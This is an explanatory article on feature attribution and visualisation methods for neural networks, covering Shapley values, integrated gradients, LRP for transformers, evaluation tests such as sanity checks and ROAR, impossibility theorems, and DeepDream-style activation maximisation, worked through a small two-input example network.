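Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a total among its parts satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal scores, parts that never change anything get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each game. Calculating these Shapley values exactly is slow when there are many parts, because the number of groups doubles with each added part. Twenty parts form more than a million groups, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample. KernelSHAP estimates them with the same kind of fitting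 as LIME, using weights that would give the exact Shapley values if it included every group.

### Why the scores disagree

The scores at (3, 1) rank the two inputs in every possible way:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 | How fast would the output change if this input rose slightly? |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 | 3 | 6 | How much did this input add as both grew from zero in proportion? |
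| Occlusion to zero | 4 | 3 | 7 | How much would the output fall if this input alone became zero? |
| Shapley values from zero | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | How much does this input add on average, over every order of joining? |

Each of these numbers is correct. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors. An engineer who wants to raise the output with the smallest adjustment should adjust x2, because it has the larger gradient. If the worry is that a sensor might fail and read zero, x1 is the greater risk, because setting it to zero changes the output more.

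Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients give different scores because the inputs interact. With only x1 present the output is 3, with only x2 it is 2, and with both it is 6, so 1 of the 6 appears only when both are present. Occlusion counts this extra 1 towards each input, so its scores add up to 7. Shapley values split it equally. The interaction comes from h2, which switches off when x2 is larger than x1. This happens when x2 is added first, but never on the straight line that integrated gradients follow.

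Sarpong and Commey show what such methods share by writing their scores as the coefficients of one additive formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is normally the output on the baseline. No formula of this kind can match all four outputs of the two-input network, because it has no term for the interaction between the inputs. The resulting error falls on different outputs for each method. The table uses a φ₀ of −1 for occlusion, because that value matches the most outputs, and 0 for the other methods.

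| Inputs present | Actual output | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x1 only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| x2 only | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The taxonomy traces differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a part to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs to try, and which quantity to conserve while working backwards through the network. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and argue that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the network only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Occlusion and Shapley values share a baseline and a way of removing inputs here, so the gap between 7 and 6 is evidence that the inputs interact. The gap between occlusion and the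 gradient is harder to interpret, because occlusion removes an input while the gradient measures the effect of a very small change to it.

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

The axioms do not always determine which method to use. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, because x1 is smaller along the line from the baseline to the input, so only x1 affects the output. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, accept that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

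### Choosing a baseline

A different baseline can reverse the sign of a score. The two-input network outputs 8 at (1, 3) and 6 at (3, 1). With (1, 3) as the baseline for (3, 1), integrated gradients divide the drop of 2 between the inputs. The gradient is (2, 2) on the first half of the line between the points and (1, 3) on the second, so its average is (1.5, 2.5). Since x1 rises by 2 and x2 falls by 2, the scores are 3 and −5. With a baseline of zero, x2 scored 3 because increasing it from 0 to 1 raised the output, but here it scores −5 because decreasing it from 3 to 1 lowers the output.

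Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero. A low output is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions would then include traces of the altered photograph. They suggest a black image for object recognition, but this raises the black ball problem again, since a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. Other options include a blurred copy of the image, the average training image, or an average of the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. The average image may not resemble any image in the data, and for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it is uniform grey.

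Methods that remove inputs face a further problem when the inputs are related. Suppose the training data were just (3, 1) and (1, 3), with an average output of 7. Shapley values can then explain why the output at (3, 1) is 1 below average, but there are two ways to fill in a missing input:

- The *interventional* approach draws the missing value from the training data regardless of the other input. The scores are 1.5 and −2.5. To calculate them, the network has to run on (3, 3) and (1, 1), which never occur in the data.
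- The *conditional* approach uses only values that occur together with the known input. If x1 is 3, x2 must be 1, so either input reveals the other and both score −0.5.

Researchers disagree about whether the interventional or the conditional approach is better. Defenders of the interventional approach object that conditional scores confuse association with causation, since an input that the network ignores can have a nonzero score if it is correlated with one that the network uses. Critics reply that the interventional approach can test the network on impossible inputs, and that its behaviour on these is a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. The interventional approach suits someone studying how the network computes its output, while the conditional approach suits someone studying how informative each input is in the data. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley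 values name the version they used.

### From pixels to tokens

Words are discrete, so researchers can't take a gradient with respect to a word directly. But a language model converts each token into an embedding, and researchers can score every number in the embedding, then add up the scores to get one per token. They usually explain the logit or probability of a single predicted token, so a long answer has a separate set of scores for each of its tokens.

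For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No token has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. In an English-to-German translation system, most of the credit for "und" went to "and". In a system that sorted questions by the type of answer they need, the scores showed that the name "charles" counted, suspiciously, towards the prediction that a question needed a yes or no.

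Occlusion applied to text is called *leave-one-out*. Researchers remove one token at a time and measure how much the output changes. This needs no access to the model's weights, but a prompt of 10,000 tokens requires 10,000 extra runs. Removing a word may also leave an ungrammatical sentence, just as occluding part of a photograph with a grey square leaves an unnatural image.

An alternative that seems to need less computation is to use the attention weights, which show how much each position draws on every other position. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace this influence back to the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that rollout ignores what the attention heads copy and everything the MLPs do. Sarpong and Commey add that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly identical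 predictions.

LRP covers these other steps, but it needs new rules for transformers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation, stopped at the attention heads. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that other early versions left out the MLP blocks. The main difficulty is that an attention head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: the attention weights A and the values V. LRP's original formula divides up sums, not products. Two methods handle the product differently:

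- CP-LRP treats A as fixed and passes all the relevance to V. Its scores show which tokens supplied the information, given where the model attended.
- AttnLRP gives half the relevance to A and half to V. It then passes A's half back to the queries and keys, so its scores also reflect why the model attended there.

If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, CP-LRP passes all of that relevance to the value, while AttnLRP passes 1 to the value and 1 to the attention weight.

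The equal split makes AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. illustrate this with the function x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If a network computes (x1·x2)·x3, AttnLRP assigns 12 to x3 and 12 to x1·x2, which it then splits equally, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x1·(x2·x3) instead, the scores are (12, 6, 6), although the function is the same. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so all three leave-one-out scores are 24 in both networks. In BERT, an older language model, You et al. found that CP-LRP came closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, mostly because of the middle and later layers.

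AttnLRP remains attractive because it is fast. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the input by a modified gradient, so one backward pass scores every token. However, each new kind of layer needs a suitable rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead attaches rules to the elementary operations that the software records during the forward pass. The same rules work for models that process both images and text, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score their tokens.

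## What an attribution map does and does not establish

People often read an attribution map as the reason for a decision. Suppose a network classifies a breast scan as malignant, and the map is brightest over a lesion. A doctor may conclude that the network would have decided otherwise without the lesion. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The map highlights the lesion.
2. The map depends on what the network learned, and not only on the scan.
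3. The network used the lesion.
4. Without the lesion, the network would have decided otherwise.

Any of these steps can fail even if the ones before it hold, and researchers have tested them with different experiments.

### Whether the map highlights the object

Activation maps are coarse, so they can miss a small object. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) combined maps from layers of different resolution. They scored the combined maps with the pointing game, which counts how often a map's peak lies inside the object that people marked. Combining layers raised the score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

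The pointing game measures only location. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores worse than an unfaithful map that highlights the boat. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore report localisation alongside tests of faithfulness and of dependence on the network's weights.

### Randomising what the network learned

If an attribution map depends on what a network learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways.

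In its weight test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input. After each stage, the paper compared a new map for the same photograph with the original map. It repeated the test on smaller networks that classified digits and clothing. In its label test, the paper trained a network on shuffled labels until the network reproduced more than 95% of them. Such a network can only memorise, so it does no better than chance on new images. The paper then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

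Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps changed in the label test, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The two-input network shows that a map can stay the same when a weight that affects the output changes. At (3, 1), changing the output weight of h2 from −1 to −5 lowers the output from 6 to −2 and changes the gradient from (1, 3) to (−3, 7). The guided scores stay at (2, 2) because guided backpropagation blocks the signal through h2 whenever that weight is negative.

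With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation between the absolute values of the scores stayed much higher. Because both methods multiply by the input, the shape of an object on a black background appears in the map whatever the weights are. The signs of the scores, however, depend on the weights. If the output weights of the two-input network change from 2 and −1 to −2 and 1, every score changes sign, but a map of absolute values looks the same.

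Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. Its output closely resembled some attribution maps. A crisp outline of a bird in an attribution map is therefore no evidence that the map reflects anything about the network.

### What the randomisation tests miss

Researchers soon began to use these tests to rank attribution methods, but the tests rank them poorly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of random noise gets nearly the best possible score. Maps score better on the weight test when they are less similar before and after randomising the weights, and two samples of noise have almost no similarity. Gradients of ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which may partly explain why they score well.

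A faithful map may also stay the same when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it. In the two-input network at (1, 3), h2 is inactive, so replacing the output weights with any random numbers a and b gives the gradient (a, a). The two inputs have equal scores before and after the change, and a method that scored them differently would be wrong. Binder and colleagues found a similar effect in ResNet-34, an image classifier whose skip connections carry activations past each layer. When they randomised a layer, the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones.

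Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these images, giving maps that highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network.

A more recent version avoids comparing two maps position by position. As *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes it, the test measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

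(complexity with random weights − complexity with learned weights) / complexity with learned weights

Pure noise is equally complex both times, so it now scores about zero instead of highest. But the test still measures only whether the weights affect the map, so a method that assigned each pixel an arbitrary function of the weights could score well.

The defensible use of randomisation tests is to reject a method for a particular job. If maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised, they can't help someone debug that network. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used the tests this way and found that maps built only from a layer's activations hardly changed when they randomised the final classifier. Such maps therefore can't explain why a network chose one class over another.

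### Deleting and inserting pixels

Testing whether a network used a region requires an intervention. In the *deletion* test, researchers remove image patches from highest score to lowest and record the network's confidence after each removal. If the scores are right, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. In the *insertion* test, they start with an empty image and restore the highest-scoring patches first, so a larger area is better.

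Both tests require a choice of what to put in place of a removed patch. For the two-input network at (3, 1), if 0 replaces removed inputs, removing x1 lowers the output more than removing x2 does, as the occlusion scores showed, so a map that ranks x1 higher scores better. If the replacement is instead −2, a value far from anything in the examples so far, removing x1 first lowers the output to 0, but removing x2 first lowers it to −3. The map that ranks x2 higher then scores better, although neither the network nor the maps have changed.

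In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect with a transformer they trained on breast MRI scans to distinguish malignant lesions, benign lesions and no lesion. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Black masking and white masking used values outside the range of any test scan. Minimum masking used the darkest value in the scan. Attention masking left the pixels unchanged but stopped the rest of the transformer from using the patch. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout weighted by gradients.

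| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, a random order does about as well as any map, probably because black patches make the scan so unfamiliar that the model's confidence collapses wherever they are. HiResCAM clearly beats the random order with attention masking, but a researcher who had used only black masking would have concluded that it was worthless.

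Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the top-ranked method changes from column to column. This is weaker evidence, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout never differ by more than 0.01, well within the margins of error. The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly, but the contrast between black masking and attention masking is large and concerns how the test works rather than how accurate the network is.

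Comparing Grad-CAM with ordinary attention rollout is unfair because Grad-CAM explains the score of one chosen class, while rollout gives the same map for every class. In the same study, averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout at 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead seems to have come from its maps being specific to one class.

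Deletion scores also depend on the network. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares image classifiers trained in the usual way with classifiers trained using losses that pull together the network's internal representations of images from the same class. With the same attribution methods, explanations of the second group tended to score better on faithfulness. A method's published score on one network may therefore not carry over to another.

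Tests of stability have a related problem. Many researchers add a little noise to an image and count it against a method if the map changes. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the noise may also have changed the network's answer. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the altered images when the noise was at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was at most 0.06. They propose comparing maps only between inputs that are close together and for which the network gives nearly the same score. This is an improvement, but it can still penalise a map for correctly showing a change in the gradient. The two-input network outputs 8.1 at (2.1, 2) and 8.2 at (2, 2.1), but its gradient changes from (1, 3) to (2, 2).

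### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy loss in a deletion test comes from the altered images being unfamiliar to the network. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network had not been trained to use it.

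Their alternative is *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The better the map, the further accuracy is supposed to fall when the features it ranks highest are removed. Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They gave it the worst possible ranking, with the useless features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 useless features had been removed.

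They then compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every level of removal, and were no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

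It is easy to read too much into these results, because ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Suppose the training data for the two-input network were only (3, 1) and (1, 3), with outputs of 6 and 8, and x1 were replaced with its average, 2. A retrained network could still get both answers right by computing x2 + 5, so x1 would count as unimportant under ROAR. But the original network did use x1, since its outputs change to 5 and 10 on the altered inputs. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Hooker and colleagues knew that redundant features could mask each other's importance, which is one reason they removed pixels at several levels.

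A map's ROAR score also depends on the shape of the area it highlights. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove, neither of which used a network. On photographs of 200 bird species, a retrained network had an accuracy of 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when the removed half was a single randomly placed rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels, whereas a rectangle may hide the whole bird.

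Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. But it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant designed to correct other faults. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one kind of map brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

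Suppose the right answer is always the result of the first of two coin flips. A map that always points to the first flip, whatever the network does, gets the best possible ROAR score but contains no information about the network. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects, so shape may also account for some of their success.

Information can also leak in the opposite direction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If researchers follow a map and cut a bird out exactly along its outline, the network can still use the bird-shaped hole to classify the image.

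Guided backpropagation shows how little the tests agree. Its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised, and it does worse than chance in ROAR. But when Binder and colleagues blurred patches of photographs without retraining the network, it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. Each procedure measures something different, so calling a method "faithful" means little without naming the test.

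### When scores can't predict what would happen

The last step in the doctor's reasoning concerns a scan that the network has not seen. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some widely used methods, the scores may give no help with such questions. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete (its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and also *linear*, meaning that if a network simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score is what it would be if that input's function were the whole network. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual form of Shapley values, satisfy both.
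- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about. A black image usually does.
- The possible networks include enough functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do.

Now take a yes-or-no question about the neighbourhood, such as "would raising this input a little raise the output?" Someone answers it by any rule that uses only the scores. Let p be the rule's chance of being right on the network where it does worst among those whose true answer is yes, and q the same for no. The theorem is that

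p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves ½ + ½, and always answering yes achieves 1 + 0.

The proof constructs two networks that have the same score and opposite behaviour. With one input x and a baseline of 0, let

f(x) = ReLU(x), g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

The functions f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 3 at x = 3, so a complete attribution method must give x a score of 3 in each. If x increases to 3.5, f rises to 3.5 while g falls to 2.5. A rule that uses only the score to predict whether this increase raises the output must treat f and g alike. If it predicts a rise with probability r, it is right with probability r on f and 1 − r on g. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule's average accuracy across the two functions is 50% for any r.

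The construction works for any two behaviours near the input, because the network's function can be adjusted further away to bring the total to the same number. It also extends to networks with many inputs because, by linearity, adding separate functions of the other inputs doesn't change the score of x. Conversely, two networks can behave identically near the input and have different scores.

This worst-case result covers every possible network, including many that no training run would produce, so it does not show that the scores are useless for typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and chose 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. They then tried to predict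 from the scores whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to guessing. But the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they did not test how well the scores predict the effect of changing many pixels together, such as those in a lesion a doctor wants to know about.

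The theorem does not apply in three cases. If the network is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. At x = 3, for example, the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g. Finally, anyone who can run the network can try the change directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs the direct approach needs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. If it can, each run at a randomly chosen value has at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so five runs succeed with probability at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. For 10 pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs.

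A later theorem applies when a ranking of features is used to learn about the task rather than about one network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking orders every pair of features. If x1 and x2 can each be determined from the other, one accurate network may rely on x1 and an equally accurate one on x2. A complete ranking that stays the same for both networks is therefore unfaithful to at least one of them. So a map that highlights the lesion for one network does not show that another network, trained on the same scans to the same accuracy, relies on the lesion too.

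### What people take from a map

A direct test of whether maps help people would show participants some images with the network's outputs, give half of them the maps as well, and ask everyone to predict the network's outputs on new images. People's reports that they like the maps are much weaker evidence. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Wollek and colleagues in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful. A radiologist may well find a map useful because it points to disease, even if the network relied on something else. In the breast scans, most methods that explain a particular class highlighted the malignant lesion, but their deletion scores differed considerably.

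A map's appearance can mislead. Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer averaged maps because they look less noisy, yet plain SmoothGrad did no better in ROAR than a single map. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake integrated-gradients maps from the network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones. That network did no better than chance on new images, so anyone reassured by its maps would have been wrong to trust it. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to people, since a person who sees only the scores uses some rule to turn them into answers.

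### Questions that remain answerable

An attribution map can suggest what to test next. If a map highlights a hospital's watermark in the corner of an X-ray, a researcher can cover the watermark and run the network again. With this check, a misleading map wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. Researchers still can't safely ignore dark regions, because an input that gets no credit can affect the output. Integrated gradients gave x2 no credit for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), but if x2 fell to 0, the output would fall from 1 to 0.

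Researchers can also find out exactly what a change would do if they specify what is removed, what replaces it and which output is measured. In the two-input network, replacing x1 with 0 at (3, 1) lowers the output by 4, whichever theory of explanation they accept. The claim that x1 is responsible for 4 of the 6 is an interpretation, and it conflicts with the Shapley value of 3.5.

The doctor can test whether the network relied on the lesion, without using a map, by replacing the lesion with healthy-looking tissue and running the network on the edited scan. A single edit could introduce artefacts that affect the output, so the doctor should try several replacements and check that the same edits to healthy parts of the scan do not change the output. If the output drops with every replacement of the lesion but not with the edits elsewhere, the doctor has good evidence that this network relied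 on the lesion in this scan.

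## How DeepDream and related methods synthesise inputs

An attribution map concerns an existing input. To learn what a unit responds to in general, researchers can search a dataset for images that activate it, but the dataset may not contain the most informative ones. Activation maximisation lets them construct an input that activates the unit instead.

### The search, step by step

The search has six steps:

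1. Freeze the weights of a trained network.
2. Choose a target φ, such as the activation of one unit.
3. Start from an input x, usually random noise.
4. Run the network on x and calculate the gradient of φ with respect to x.
5. Move x a small step along the gradient and apply the image prior.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until φ is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write step 5 as

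x ← x + ε₁·∂φ/∂x − ε₂·∂R/∂x

Here R is the image prior, and ε₁ and ε₂ control how far each term moves the image. Some priors are operations instead of penalties. For example, researchers can replace the last term by blurring the image slightly at every step.

In the two-input network, let the target be the output y, and let the prior be a rule that the input must have length 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the gradient and then rescales the input. Starting from (1, 0), the search goes as follows:

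| Step | Input | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.26) | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.47) | 0.42 | 2.29 |
| 3 | (0.79, 0.62) | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| 4 | (0.70, 0.72) | 0 | 2.83 |

Further steps bring the input to (0.71, 0.71), where y is highest. This result correctly shows that y is high when both inputs are positive and about equal. But h2 is zero there, so the result doesn't show that the network contains a unit that lowers y. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it reveals the effect of h2, because it leads to the lowest point, (0.71, −0.71), where h1 is 0, h2 is 1.41 and y is −1.41.

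The result also depends on the starting point. From (−1, 0), both middle units are inactive, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A quarter of all starting directions have this problem. In larger networks, the search may also stop at a local peak lower than the highest one.

The target can be a unit at one position, a whole channel, a layer or the score for a class. For a class, researchers can maximise either the logit or the probability. If a network has two classes with logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second logit to −1 raises this to 95% without changing the evidence for the first class. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising logits gives better-looking images, possibly for this reason. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to produce a high logit for "impala"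 too, because the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the probability discourages such shared features, so it is the better choice for finding out what distinguishes one class from another.

### From digits to DeepDream

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation under that name in 2009, using networks trained on handwritten digits. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that researchers had already applied very similar methods to early neural networks. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the technique to the class scores of a deep convolutional network. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues extended it to units in every layer and released software that shows a unit's synthesised images next to its live response to webcam video.

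DeepDream appeared in the same month, June 2015. Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code two weeks later, and their announcement, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), invited people to supply their own image and choose which layers to enhance. The search starts from that image instead of from noise, and nobody specifies what should appear in it. According to the accompanying notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the target is the overall size of a layer's activations. In the code, this amounts to

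φ(x) = ½ Σ hᵢ², with gradient Σ hᵢ · ∂hᵢ/∂x

Each unit affects the image in proportion to its activation. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the units that respond to birds are slightly active, so the next step makes the cloud more bird-like. The same units then activate more strongly and have a larger effect on the following step.

In the two-input network, the middle activations h1 and h2 at (3, 1) are 4 and 2. The gradient is 4·(1, 1) + 2·(1, −1) = (6, 2), and a step of 0.1 times the gradient changes the input to (3.6, 1.2) and the activations to 4.8 and 2.4. The stronger unit gains twice as much as the weaker one. At (1, 3) only h1 is active, so the gradient is (4, 4). The same step changes the input to (1.4, 3.4), which raises h1 from 4 to 4.8 and leaves h2 at zero.

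Other versions use different targets. A tutorial for the machine-learning library TensorFlow maximises the average activation, so every active unit counts equally. At (3, 1) this gives the gradient (1, 0), and a step of 0.2 raises both activations by 0.2. Mahendran and Vedaldi weight each unit by its activation on the original photograph and keep those weights fixed. Their first step has the same direction as DeepDream's, but patterns that emerge during the search gain no extra weight.

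What appears depends on the choice of layer. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that lower layers tend to produce strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produce complex features or whole objects. Their network was trained mostly on pictures of animals, so it filled clouds with animals. The photograph also affects the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

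### Working at several scales

A unit in a convolutional network responds to an area of a fixed number of pixels. If DeepDream ran only on a large photograph, all the patterns from one layer would be about the same size. The notebook therefore makes three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the last, and works upwards:

1. Run ten steps on the smallest copy.
2. Subtract the original pixels of that copy, which leaves only the detail that the search has added.
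3. Enlarge the detail by a factor of 1.4 and add it to the next copy.
4. Run ten more steps, and continue up to the full size.

For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the smallest copy is about 373 pixels wide. A face 50 pixels across on that copy becomes about 137 pixels across in the final picture, and the later rounds fill it with finer patterns. Adding only the detail to each new copy also keeps the original photograph sharp, whereas enlarging the whole picture would blur it.

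People can also steer the result with a second picture, called a guide. In one example, the notebook records a layer's activations on a photograph of flowers, and pushes the activations at every position in the main image towards the best-matching ones from the flowers. Without a guide, repeatedly feeding the output back in with a slight zoom produces an endless sequence of images. The original photograph soon stops influencing the images, and some patterns appear more often than others.

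### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

Without an image prior, activation maximisation usually produces images that look like television static. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classified as a bell pepper, though no person could recognise a pepper in it. If the search starts from a photograph, it may produce an *adversarial example*, such as a picture of a school bus that a network classifies as an ostrich after barely visible changes.

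Changes that look like noise can strongly activate a unit partly because an image contains so many pixels. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the unit's activation by 150,000 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 15. The change looks like noise because neighbouring weights may have opposite signs. Real networks are not this simple, but Yosinski and colleagues cite work that attributes such images to networks behaving almost linearly over small changes. Training does little to prevent this because it uses only natural images, which leaves the network's response to other images largely unspecified.

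The gradient also tends to favour fine detail. Many layers skip positions as they slide a filter across an image, or keep only the largest activation in each small area. *Feature Visualization* shows that both operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues suggest another cause. In the first layer of their networks, the filters for the finest patterns had an average activation of 5.4, compared with 90 for the coarsest. A second-layer unit that uses both equally would need weights about 17 times larger for the fine ones. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would change fine patterns much more than coarse ones. They call this explanation tentative, and nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

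### Smoothing and shifting the image

*Total variation* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi use a version with an adjustable exponent β:

R(x) = Σ ((right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)²)^(β/2)

The table shows the penalty for three rows of five pixels.

| Row of pixels | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 (noise) | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (sharp edge) | 1 | 1 |
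| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 (gradual slope) | 1 | 0.25 |

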